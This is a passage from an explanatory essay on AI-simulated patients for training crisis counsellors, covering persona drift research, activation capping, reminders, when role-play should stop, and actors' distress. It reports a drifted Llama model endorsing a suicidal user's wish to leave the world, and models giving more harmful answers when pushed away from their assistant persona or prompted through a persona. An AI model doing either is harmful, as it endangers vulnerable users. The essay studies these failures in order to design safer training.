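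Each of the 164 test cases gives the model a conversation so far and a new message from the counsellor, and the model writes one reply. In 65 cases the counsellor asks about the persona, sometimes about facts the profile leaves out. Another 45 test coherence, for example by having the counsellor repeat a question the client has already answered. In the remaining 54 the counsellor does something unexpected, such as asking for the longest river in the world, advising a mother to lock her son in until he tells the truth, or telling the client not to waste the counsellor's time.

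Three people and GPT-4 rated the replies of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on a three-level scale. The table shows how many replies each rater gave the top rating.

| Judge | Fits the conversation | Fits the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 85% | 88% |
| Rater 2 | 95% | 90% |
| Rater 3 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 66% |

GPT-4 was harsher largely because it often marked the client down for the counsellor's rudeness or irrelevant questions. Most of the replies it failed came from the cases with unexpected messages.

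The human ratings are not very reliable either. Agreement on whether a reply fitted the persona was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The raters usually agreed about good replies but disagreed about which ones were faulty. They all found one reply too unemotional. The counsellor had told the client to leave the chat if the counselling didn't help, and the client answered, "Okay, thanks for the help." The reply sounds like a polite assistant, although nothing in it contradicts a profile.

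A success rate of 90 percent per reply is also less reassuring over a whole session. If one reply in ten were out of character, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 20 replies without a lapse would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An ordinary session should go better than this, since the researchers chose many of the messages to be difficult. But each test covers only one reply, so it can't detect gradual drift, and the researchers suspect the model would do worse if the provocation lasted several turns.

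They also had people rank the replies of eight model versions. Vicuna came first, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came last. Compressing models to run on cheaper computers made no noticeable difference. All these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients* notes that older models such as ChatGPT-3.5 had more trouble staying in the patient role than newer ones.

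### Why the character fades

Newer models still drift out of character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. Without any intervention, the student's average total score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. A profile of depression could plausibly fade in a similar way, though ADHD isn't distress and the friend was another language model.

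One proposed explanation is that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. To test a chatbot partway through, they replaced its partner's message with a standard question and checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's.

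The software sends the profile to the model at every turn, so the model never loses it. But when the model chooses its next word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, and these weights always add up to 1. The prompt's share is

prompt's share = sum of the attention weights on the prompt's words

In a smaller Llama model, Li and colleagues found that the prompt's share of the model's attention stayed fairly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would instead fall gradually, and a 500-word profile would get half the attention after 500 words of conversation and a tenth after 4,500. They point out that this shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together. Still, when they artificially raised attention to the prompt, using a method they call split-softmax, the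 model kept to its instructions with less loss of general ability than with two other remedies.

Another explanation is that assistant training makes the model return to its assistant character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the argument that, when models talk without a human partner, they settle into whatever character training reinforced most. In a commercial chatbot, training reinforces the assistant character most.

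The other speaker's words can also draw an AI out of character. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents and found that an agent sometimes took over its partner's role, so that a hotel guest began to talk like the hotel. In sales conversations, this happened 5 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model. It was rarer in medical consultations, at 2 percent for GPT-5, 15 to 18 percent for Gemini 2.5 models, 30 percent for a small Llama model and zero for the other models. The change typically came around the seventh or eighth turn. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference.

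An AI patient that starts to sound like a doctor might be reverting to its usual assistant role or copying the doctor it is talking to, and the transcript would look much the same either way. Shekkizhar and colleagues expect a human partner to correct such a slip. An experienced counsellor probably would, but a novice might welcome the advice and not correct it.

### Measuring the distance from the assistant

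Researchers can also look for drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used activations to find what they call persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they subtracted the average activations when a model doesn't show a trait, such as sycophancy, from the average when it does. Researchers can measure how far a reply's activations lie along the resulting vector. They can also add the vector as the model writes to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

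Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to whole characters. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, had three open models answer 240 questions as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and also as themselves. They then calculated

assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the characters

A reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. Moving the activations away from the assistant made models take on a role more fully. For example, when Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

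Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track how models shifted during conversations. They had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Emotional disclosures and requests for a particular voice moved models away from the assistant, while practical questions and well-defined tasks kept them near it.

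The model was the helper in those conversations, so the results don't transfer directly to an AI patient, but they suggest how a trainee might break the role by accident. "What could you do to sleep better?" is a reasonable question for a client, but it resembles a request for advice and could prompt the model to answer as an assistant. "What was last night like?" is less likely to do that.

One of the team's case studies fits this idea. They told Qwen to play a dealer in inside information. Questions about the dealer's background moved it further from its assistant persona, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough requests for explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. Nobody has yet checked whether a counsellor's questions affect AI patients in the same way.

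The closest evidence is in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026). Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates a chatbot's user from the assistant. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the difference between the average activations. When the model later played users in longer conversations, its activations moved away from the user's side as the conversation went on, whether the prompt gave only a goal or a full profile.

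### A safer assistant may be a worse actor

A model that drifts from its assistant persona can be dangerous in ordinary use. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually talked of leaving the world behind. Llama, which had by then drifted far from its usual persona, endorsed the idea.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the model's position on the axis:

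new activations = old activations − v × min(position − floor, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the position is above the floor, the last term is 0 and the activations don't change. If the floor is 10 and the position is 7, the term is −3, and subtracting it raises the position by 3, back to the floor. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a persona to get a model to misbehave, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In a replay of the Llama conversation, the capped model treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

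An AI patient has to move away from the assistant's usual character, which capping prevents. Martin is guarded and tired, and he doesn't want to be useful to anyone. Lu and colleagues set the floor at about the assistant's typical position, so a capped model might still call itself Martin but play him as calm, clear and cooperative. They didn't test capped models as patients, but this prediction follows from their finding that models take on roles more fully when they move away from the assistant.

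Simply pushing the model away from its assistant persona isn't a good solution either. The further models were from that persona, the more often they answered harmful requests. The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant.

Jeong and colleagues had a model play a student struggling with maths and pushed it towards the user's role. The model expressed doubt in 39 percent of messages without a push and 57 percent with the strongest one, compared with 34 percent for real students. The push made its writing more like that of real students in general, but when the prompt described an individual student's writing style, the strongest push lowered the model's similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5. The same effect could make the lack of variety among AI patients worse.

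*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that a model may distinguish the assistant from a role-played character partly through the same machinery that separates the assistant from storytelling. If so, it may be hard to hold a model firmly to the assistant without weakening its fiction.

A training service that runs its own models could cap the model that gives feedback but not the one that plays the patient, as long as something else can end the role-play when a trainee needs help. A service that uses a commercial chatbot has to accept whatever the supplier has done to stabilize it.

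### Reminders and corrections

The simplest way to keep the model in character is to repeat the patient's description. *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025) describes a virtual-reality medical training system that resends the patient's identity, backstory, personality and illness to the model each time the trainee speaks.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder over 1,200 conversations. Some models received a two-sentence reminder of their persona, and others received the whole profile again. In a third version, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with those at the start and wrote a short correction for the next reply. The average score at the start was between 26 and 28 in every group.

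| What the model received | Reduction in the rate of drift | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7.6 |
| A short reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole profile | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| A specific correction | 87% | 18.9 |

Reminding the model only when it had drifted worked no better overall than reminding it on a schedule. The effect of reminders also wore off quickly, as scores stayed roughly level across stretches that included a scheduled reminder and fell by about five points across those that didn't. For the student with moderate ADHD, short reminders had no statistically significant effect, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a mildly depressed patient.

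The specific corrections did much better, but the comparison was biased in their favor. The model that wrote them had access to ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so the corrections were partly tailored to that measure. They were also meant to keep the student as symptomatic as at the start. That makes sense for ADHD during one chat, but if a trainee earned Martin's trust, corrections like these could undo the effect on him.

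Shekkizhar and colleagues had each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply. This reduced role-swapping in sales conversations to 9 percent, though they couldn't test it on Gemini models, one of which had swapped roles most often. Repeating the agents' identities every few turns disrupted the conversation.

Shortening the conversation history is no more dependable. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models for changes in their ordinary assistant persona during long coding sessions. Compressing the earlier conversation, which should give the original instructions more weight, didn't reliably reverse these changes.

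### Letting the patient change for a reason

Training the model can make the character more stable, but only if the training rewards the right kind of stability. Abdulhai and colleagues used three measures of consistency. One checks each reply against the profile, another checks it against everything the character has said before, and the last checks whether the conversation still implies the right answers to questions about the character. The first is simply

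consistency = replies that fit the profile / all replies

with another model judging whether each reply fits. Llama 3.1 8B, playing patients with conditions such as depression, anxiety or grief, scored 0.66. The researchers then used this measure as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the patient's consistency rose by 37.6 percent. It remained high in conversations of up to 60 turns. On the mental health conversations, the judge's verdicts matched people's 88 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 75 percent of the time.

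The weak point in Abdulhai and colleagues' method is its definition of a consistent patient as one who keeps plausibly showing the condition while receiving advice or empathy. A patient who never responded to either would score very well. They acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective, and that this matters especially in counselling. ResistClient's training, which scored whether a reaction suited the client's situation at that moment, is closer to what a trainee needs.

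Tests for drift can also measure the wrong thing. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the character the same questions during a conversation, such as what motivates them at this stage of life, and comparing the answers with those from the start. But as Leins and colleagues point out, models can go on answering direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour has changed. For example, Martin might still say he is depressed when asked, even though he no longer chats like a depressed person.

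A more promising approach is to record the patient's state outside the model and let it change only for a reason. *PatientAct* does this with a trust score, and the instructions attached to each of the trainee's messages also serve as a reminder. Mohta and colleagues describe an earlier system in which an "Emotion Director" infers the patient's emotional state from the latest exchange and guides the next reply. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for palliative care training, also makes changes in emotion central to its design.

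The rule can be written into the prompt instead. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) includes an instruction that the patient must not recover just because the conversation is nearing its end. A few supportive replies may make the patient more willing to talk, but real improvement should take sustained understanding or a new way of seeing the problem. An instruction is much simpler than a separate record, but it may lose influence along with the rest of the prompt.

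At the other extreme, a designer can fix the patient's course in advance, which prevents drift but limits how much the patient can respond to the trainee. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) criticises a simulator called PsyClient for this, because a fixed course keeps the client consistent but restricts what the counsellor can try.

Several models can divide the work, with one tracking the patient's state, another writing the reply and a third checking it, as Roleplay-doh's software checks drafts against its rules. Each extra step adds cost and delay. The checker also needs testing against human judgement. If it made the same mistake as GPT-4 in the VirCo study, it might flag a client who snaps at a rude counsellor as out of character and replace the reply with a polite one.

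## When the role-play should stop

Trainers usually want an AI patient to stay in character, but sometimes the role-play has to end. A trainee may become upset, or write something true about their own life. When an actor plays the patient, the actor or the teacher may notice and stop the exercise. Trainees often use an AI patient with nobody else present, so designers have to decide in advance what should end the role-play and what should happen next.

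### Before and after the exercise

Simulation with people normally begins with a briefing on the aims and practical arrangements. The briefing includes a "fiction contract", in which trainees agree to treat the scenario as real and teachers promise to treat trainees with respect. The simulation is followed by a debriefing, a guided discussion in which trainees review what happened and leave the scenario behind.

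Trainees can only consent to a distressing exercise if they know roughly what it may contain and can refuse without penalty. Refusing is difficult where practice is compulsory, as it is for new 988 counsellors at Volunteers of America Western Washington. A teacher can offer a different case, but someone who will answer a suicide line has to face the subject eventually. If they can't, it is better to find out in training, with a supervisor present, than during a real call.

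Warnings about content can also spoil the exercise, because a trainee who knows that the next patient is suicidal no longer has to notice the hints. The teacher can instead give one warning for the whole course that any patient may bring up suicide, self-harm or abuse, without saying which patients will. Trainees who need to avoid a subject for now can tell the teacher privately, and the teacher can leave those cases out.

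Some trainees have attempted suicide themselves or lost someone to it. Excluding them would be a mistake, since peer supporters often draw on this kind of experience. Requiring trainees to disclose their history would be intrusive and would miss those who choose not to mention it. It is safer to give everyone the same choice of cases, way to stop the role-play and follow-up, so that nobody has to explain why they need them.

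The signal to stop should be a word or gesture that couldn't be mistaken for part of the scene. "I can't do this" is a poor choice, because a trainee might say it in character or out of frustration. Everyone also has to know beforehand that stopping won't lower a trainee's mark.

### When trainees don't know what is staged

Teachers always withhold some information, because trainees would learn very little from a patient whose every reply they knew in advance. Deception goes further, for example by giving trainees false information or hiding that a colleague is acting.

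A good explanation after a deceptive exercise doesn't necessarily restore trust. In *Trickery or training?*, Brazil (2022) describes an exercise in which her team had prepared for one patient from a road accident. More patients arrived, the accident turned out to involve a truck carrying toxic gas, and staff, some of them in on the plan, began to collapse. The debriefing drew useful lessons about leadership, but she still felt "tricked" and wondered what other deception was coming.

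A systematic review of deception in health care simulation searched the literature up to December 2023 and found 12 relevant publications among thousands of records. Supporters argue that deception makes a scenario more realistic and lets trainees practise for surprises and difficult colleagues. Critics warn that it can cause anxiety and shame, create distrust that carries over from the classroom to the ward, and make trainees dislike simulation altogether.

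Only two of the 12 studies were randomized trials. Friedman and colleagues ran both, with 78 second-year anaesthesia trainees in total. In each trial, a senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions while a patient's airway was failing. Observers scored how strongly the trainee objected, from 1 (said nothing) to 6 (took over the case). The reviewers combined the trials and found that deception lowered the score by 1.09 points (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.41). They call this strong evidence that deception harms performance.

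That conclusion goes too far. The first trial, published in 2015, compared senior doctors who were strict with the trainee with ones who were open, not deception with honesty. The 2022 trial came closer to testing deception, because it varied whether the senior doctor appeared to be a fellow participant or someone playing a part. Trainees who thought the doctor was a fellow participant had a median score of 4, compared with 5 for the others.

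The lower score may be more accurate. Contradicting a senior colleague is harder than contradicting someone you know is acting, so trainees who know may look braver than they would be at work. Neither trial tested whether trainees spoke up more readily afterwards, so the trials can't show whether deception helps or hinders learning. No trainee reported being upset, but the researchers told them the truth soon after the scenario and didn't measure distress with an established scale.

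This suggests that a volunteer who calmly asks an AI patient about suicide may still hesitate with a real caller. The Frankfurt study is more encouraging, because students who mistook an actor for a real patient did no better in a later examination than students who knew the patient was an actor. The results are compatible because Friedman's team measured behaviour during the scenario, while the Frankfurt team measured it weeks after practice.

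A text-based crisis line could easily deceive its volunteers by putting AI patients in the queue with real contacts. The service would see how volunteers work when they believe the danger is real, but they would then have reason to wonder whether any contact was a test. A volunteer who suspects that a suicidal person is software may take less care, and that risk seems too high for a training exercise. A service that wants to test volunteers with AI patients could at least keep the tests in a separate practice queue.

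### Alone at midnight

A volunteer practising alone at home has no teacher to notice if they stop typing because they are crying. Software can still do some of what a teacher would, such as warning about content, offering a choice of cases, and keeping a stop button and a crisis line number on the screen. The button should work outside the language model, because the model may treat a stop phrase typed into the conversation as part of the scene.

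A stop phrase that brings up feedback, like the "simulation over" that Castañeda's students use, suits a trainee who has finished, but someone who stops because the case is too close to their own experience doesn't need feedback on how they used open questions. The software should therefore have a second exit that leads to a short question about how the trainee is and a way to reach a person, without a score.

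Automated feedback cannot replace debriefing, because it covers only what the trainee wrote, while debriefing also covers how the conversation affected them. An AI patient may still be hopeless when the session ends because its profile requires it, and the trainee may then log off without talking to anyone. The software can at least state that the patient was fictional, ask what the trainee is still thinking about, and offer a conversation with a supervisor the next day.

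Trainees may also turn to the practice software for help. According to the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), many people now turn to chatbots when they are struggling, including in a suicidal crisis. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes the association's AI taskforce, whose work includes guidance for the technology sector. A volunteer who wouldn't call a colleague late at night might confide in an AI patient, because that conversation is already open and about the same feelings.

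### One message with two meanings

Suppose a volunteer named Hannah is practising with Sofia, the student in *PatientAct* who thinks about death. Sofia says she is tired of hearing that it will pass. Hannah writes, "I know. Some nights I don't want to wake up either."

This could be part of the exercise, since volunteers sometimes share an experience to show that they understand, and a beginner might invent one. It could also be true. Or Hannah may be doing both, using something real because it seemed to fit, and she may not have decided how serious it is.

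If the software wrongly treats the message as a disclosure, it interrupts the exercise just as Hannah is trying something difficult. She may feel accused, especially if a supervisor receives an alert. She may also learn that talking openly about suicide makes the other person withdraw, which is the opposite of what the exercise should teach. If this happens often, trainees will dismiss the warning without reading it, or avoid the subject.

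If the software wrongly stays in role, it answers Hannah's disclosure as Sofia, a character designed to be hard to comfort. Sofia might reply, "Then you get it. What's the point?" Though fitting for a simulated patient, that reply is terrible for a suicidal person to read. No one asks Hannah whether she is safe, and she may conclude that telling someone made no difference.

The second mistake is much worse, so the software should act even when a disclosure is unlikely. Let p be the probability that the message is a real disclosure, S the cost of wrongly staying in the role and L the cost of wrongly leaving it. Then

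expected cost of staying = p × S

expected cost of leaving = (1 − p) × L

and leaving is better whenever

p > L / (L + S)

If staying wrongly is 100 times as bad as leaving wrongly, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Even a standard of 1 percent can be hard to meet when real disclosures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 practice sessions include a real disclosure, and an alarm catches 9 of them. If the alarm is triggered by any words about death, it might also go off in 20 percent of the other sessions, because trainees are there to use those words. That makes 1,998 false alarms, so 0.45 percent of the alarms are real. If the alarm instead takes context into account and goes off wrongly in 2 percent of the other sessions, it produces about 200 false alarms, and 4.3 percent of its alarms are real.

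The software can also pause the role-play and ask whether the trainee is in trouble. Suppose a short question does a tenth as much harm as wrongly ending the exercise, and half the trainees who are in trouble admit it. If wrongly ending the exercise counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly continuing counts as 100, the expected harm of asking is 0.1 + 0.5 × p × 100, where p is the probability that the trainee is in trouble. The table uses these invented figures.

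| Type of alarm | Alarms that are real | Cost of staying | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about death | 0.45% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Words in context | 4.3% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.96 |

If there is a weak signal that a trainee is in trouble, the software should ask them about it, and if the signal is stronger, it should end the role-play immediately. Asking is better than carrying on only if enough trainees answer honestly. If only one in ten of those in trouble admitted it, the loss from asking after a weak signal would be 0.50, slightly more than from carrying on. Trainees are more likely to be honest if they know who will see their answer and that they won't lose their place on the course because of it.

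### What the software can look for

The best signal to stop is an explicit one, such as the trainee pressing the stop button or saying "this is about me now". Without that, software has to go by whose life the message describes. A trainee who asks "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" is doing what a counsellor should. Hannah's message describes her own wish to die and doesn't return to Sofia with a question. A reference to tonight, a detail that fits neither Sofia's profile nor the counsellor's role, or a sudden change in how Hannah writes would make it more likely that the disclosure is real.

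Other signals are harder to interpret. A trainee who repeats the same suicidal case late at night may be in trouble or may be preparing for an assessment. Long pauses are ambiguous too. Tracking trainees' habits across sessions would provide more evidence, but it would also amount to monitoring their mental health, which they should know about and agree to.

The model playing Sofia is poorly suited to judge whether a trainee is really distressed, because it is instructed to treat everything as part of the scene. A separate model can check the trainee's messages for signs of real distress and hold back Sofia's reply while it does so. This second model needs testing on realistic trainee messages, including awkwardly worded personal disclosures, since a detector that works in ordinary chat could fail when half the messages mention suicide.

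When the software steps in, its message should look different from Sofia's and appear under another name. It might read: "I've paused Sofia, who is fictional. Was that part of the practice, or is it true for you?" If Hannah was practising, the conversation can resume where it stopped. If she was writing about herself, the software should keep Sofia switched off, ask whether Hannah is in immediate danger, and help her reach a crisis line or someone she trusts. If she doesn't answer, the software shouldn't assume she is safe.

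For the same reason, the AI should say yes when a trainee sincerely asks whether the patient is an AI. Trainees already know this, so one who asks has probably stepped out of the exercise or lost track of it. Answering interrupts the realism for a few seconds, but a character who insists on being human could leave a lonely or confused trainee believing that a real person is listening.

### What the developers' rules cover

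Most training services build on a commercial model, so the developer's rules also affect when the role-play stops. Anthropic has let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users since August 2025. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, reports that there is one firm exception, which is that Claude won't end a chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Similarly, in training, the software can have its character, Sofia, leave the conversation, but it must keep responding to Hannah, the trainee.

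From November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy also bans sustained and purposeless cruelty towards its models. It exempts ordinary frustration and "dark creative themes", so a bleak case or a tactless trainee shouldn't violate the policy.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, told them to avoid gratuitous abuse unless someone explicitly asks for it in an acceptable context (OpenAI, 2025). Under that exception, a model could play a hostile patient. OpenAI published an updated version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance built around five values, including minimizing harm and being faithful to what people intend.

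One rule in OpenAI's Model Spec bears on Hannah's case. The rule, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that a model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation. It covers actions in general and wasn't written for role-play, but the distress a fictional patient causes a trainee is real. The exception poses a risk for designers, because a prompt that tells the model to treat everything the trainee writes as practice could be read as an explicit instruction not to treat that distress as real.

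Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on the model's character. Rules are easier for a training service to check, while a model with good judgement may cope better with a message the rules don't cover. Neither approach guarantees how a model will respond to Hannah's message. OpenAI has built tests to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the document as a "north star" that the company is still working towards. A service has to test its own simulated patients, with its own prompts, on messages like Hannah's.

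### A plan without a method

A suicide-assessment exercise needs a patient who can talk about dying. The trainee has to find out whether the patient intends to act, has a plan and the means to carry it out, and how soon they might do so. Recognizing ambivalence is just as important. A patient may want the pain to end and also want to see her sister graduate, and a trainee who notices only the first wish misses a reason to live that they could build on.

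None of this requires instructions that someone could use. Sofia can say that she has worked out how she would do it and that what she needs is in her room. The trainee then knows that she has a plan and the means close by, and has to respond. A name, a quantity or a sequence of steps would add risk without changing what the trainee should do next.

Volunteers mustn't freeze when real callers describe methods. They can practise staying calm with a fictional caller who names only a broad category of method. Clinicians may also need to judge how dangerous a plan is, but a fictional patient is a bad source for the medical facts because the model may invent them. Teachers can cover those facts separately, with reliable material and someone present to answer questions. The trainee may also be at risk, and transcripts can reach people who never agreed to read them.

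OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec set a similar limit. It barred "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, even for informational purposes, but allowed neutral facts. A training purpose therefore shouldn't unlock more detail, which also means people gain less by falsely claiming one.

The simplest safeguard is to leave the method out of the profile, though a model may make one up if a trainee keeps asking. The prompt can give the patient a reason to refuse, and a separate check can catch any details the model still reveals. When Hannah asks exactly what Sofia would do, Sofia can answer, "I don't want to say. But it's here." A volunteer can still ask whether Sofia would put some distance between herself and it tonight, and who could help her, without knowing what it is.

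## What portraying distress does to the performer

A way to stop the role-play protects the person playing the patient as well as the trainee, but performers don't always use it. Wiechula, Chur-Hansen and Davies (2024), in *Experiences of Simulated Patients Involved in Difficult Conversations*, interviewed 12 simulated patients in Adelaide who regularly acted in scenes about subjects such as death and mental illness. One became so uncomfortable during a scene that the safe word seemed necessary, but didn't say it because the students were learning a great deal and the performer didn't want to ruin the session.

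### What actors take home

Simulated patients often have symptoms of stress, though usually mild ones. At Maastricht University, van Dalen, Rethans and Bokken (2004), in *Performance-related stress symptoms in simulated patients*, surveyed everyone who had played a patient over a year, and 84 percent replied. Of these, 73 percent had had stress symptoms from the work. The average was four symptoms per person, with a severity of 2.2 on a five-point scale.

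The survey covered the university's whole range of roles, and nothing the researchers measured predicted who would have symptoms. The survey therefore can't show that playing a suicidal patient is harder than playing one with a sore knee.

Some performers develop physical symptoms that match the part. Rybak, Decavele and colleagues (2025), in *When simulation becomes physical*, studied 244 people who played patients in examinations at a Paris medical school, most of them young women studying health professions. They asked about new sensations that the performers linked to the role, such as stomach pain after playing someone with an abdominal condition. On the day of the examination, 12 percent reported such symptoms, and 11 percent reported them during the following week. Among the 180 who answered both times, 20 percent reported symptoms at least once, and 3 percent reported them both times.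 Three people saw a doctor.

Performers who had personally had a similar illness were more at risk. Their odds of symptoms were 3.07 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 7.07), where

odds = probability / (1 − probability)

For example, if 15 percent of the other performers had symptoms, odds 3.07 times as high would mean that about 35 percent of those who had been ill themselves had symptoms.

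These figures may overstate the effect of acting. Two of the three questions named sensations that matched the performer's role, and people asked about stomach pain tend to notice their stomachs. Rybak and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who hadn't acted, and with 20 different scenarios they couldn't compare psychiatric roles with others.

Interviews provide more detail about the effects of distressing roles, although they can't show how common those effects are. *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* draws on focus groups with 23 simulated patients and describes an actor who played the partner of a man dying in intensive care. The actor had pictured taking him home to a room overlooking the garden he had tended for decades. When the doctor said he had to stay in hospital, the actor, who hadn't planned to cry, burst into tears. Other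 performers have described exhaustion, poor sleep and, after intense psychiatric roles, effects that lasted several days.

A trainee's manner can hurt too. Potts, Gupta and Daly (2026), in *Meeting a human, not a medical condition*, had three professional actors watch recordings of their sessions with 16 psychiatrists, who all knew that the patients were actors. One actor had played a woman who took an overdose after a break-up. When a psychiatrist told her she had "a big broken heart", the actor felt that the psychiatrist thought she was exaggerating, and lost trust in the psychiatrist. With other psychiatrists, the actors felt respected and formed what they considered a real bond. They described all this in the first person, so it is hard to tell how much of the hurt was the actor's and how much was the character's.

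People who found such work unbearable are probably missing from these studies. The performers in Wiechula and colleagues' study had done the work for almost 19 years on average, and 11 of the 12 were trained actors. Beginners may find it harder. Of the 15 junior psychiatrists who played patients in Chaturvedi and Chandra's exercise in Bangalore, two felt very uncomfortable and 12 wanted more guidance on the role.

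### Getting out of the role

Performers call leaving a character "de-roling". One performer in the Adelaide focus groups compared it to taking off a coat and hanging it up with the character's problems still in the pockets. Another had recently played the same bad-news scene about 28 times and didn't find it taxing, because it drew on nothing personal. That fits the Paris finding about performers who had been ill themselves. Performers in the groups recommended talking to others who do the same work when the usual technique fails after a bad day.

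Organisers can also act before the scene begins. One coordinator in Adelaide emailed a performer the details of a case about mandatory reporting and asked whether it would be all right. *When I say … Simulated 'patients'*, a 2026 article, argues that performers should be free to refuse a role, and quotes one who wanted to be able to turn down anything "too close to home". Chaturvedi and Chandra recommend debriefing performers after roles that involve grief or a suicide attempt.

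Clear instructions may also help. Iuul, Dieckmann and Bruun (2026), in *Pre-roling*, describe medical students in Copenhagen who played patients and spent much of each scene trying to guess what the teacher wanted. One was on a trolley when the trainees realised they had forgotten the oxygen and pretended to give her some. She didn't know whether to play along or pass out. Iuul and colleagues propose that the teacher and performer agree on the purpose, story and tone beforehand, partly because performers can harm their own health by immersing themselves in a role.

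It isn't clear whether clinicians or professional actors cope better with portraying distress. *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* used clinicians, on the grounds that actors have difficulty leaving the roles of deeply disturbed patients. The Adelaide actors, however, believe their training lets them separate themselves from a character. Neither study compared the two groups, and none of the research described here tested whether a de-roling routine works.

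### The case for using a machine instead

An AI patient can play a suicidal caller repeatedly, at any hour, without requiring a person to act out distress. This is a good reason to use one for scenarios that must be repeated many times, or that the available performers would rather refuse. It is a weaker reason to replace actors altogether, since their symptoms from these roles are mostly mild and many of them value the work.

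Trainees would also lose some feedback if models replaced actors, because an actor who feels dismissed can tell them so afterwards. A model can write that it felt dismissed, but nobody knows whether it would be describing a real feeling.

Portraying distress might affect a model in three separate ways. Distressing text might change what the model writes later in the same conversation. Training on distressed or hostile characters might change how it behaves outside the role. The model might also suffer, though the first two effects could both occur without it feeling anything.

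### Distress that stays in the conversation

The best-known experiment, reported in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people. The model rated 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4 according to its "current state". Totals run from 20 to 80, and a person who scores 45 or more is highly anxious. With no other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8. When a 300-word first-person account of a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush, came before each statement, the average rose to 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average was 44.4.

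GPT-4 read a story and then answered questions about itself, rather than playing a patient. Ben-Zion and colleagues say that they use "anxiety" as a metaphor, and they took some care over the measurement, for example by reordering the answers and rewording the statements. A neutral text raised the scores less than the traumatic stories did.

According to TU Dresden (2026), Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues extended the idea to six models and seven states, including sadness, anger and stress. A mindfulness exercise again lowered the scores. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels. The most striking result, a negative bias after induced sadness, came from only one model. He also thinks it is unclear whether a model reproduces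 a state "or merely plays a role well".

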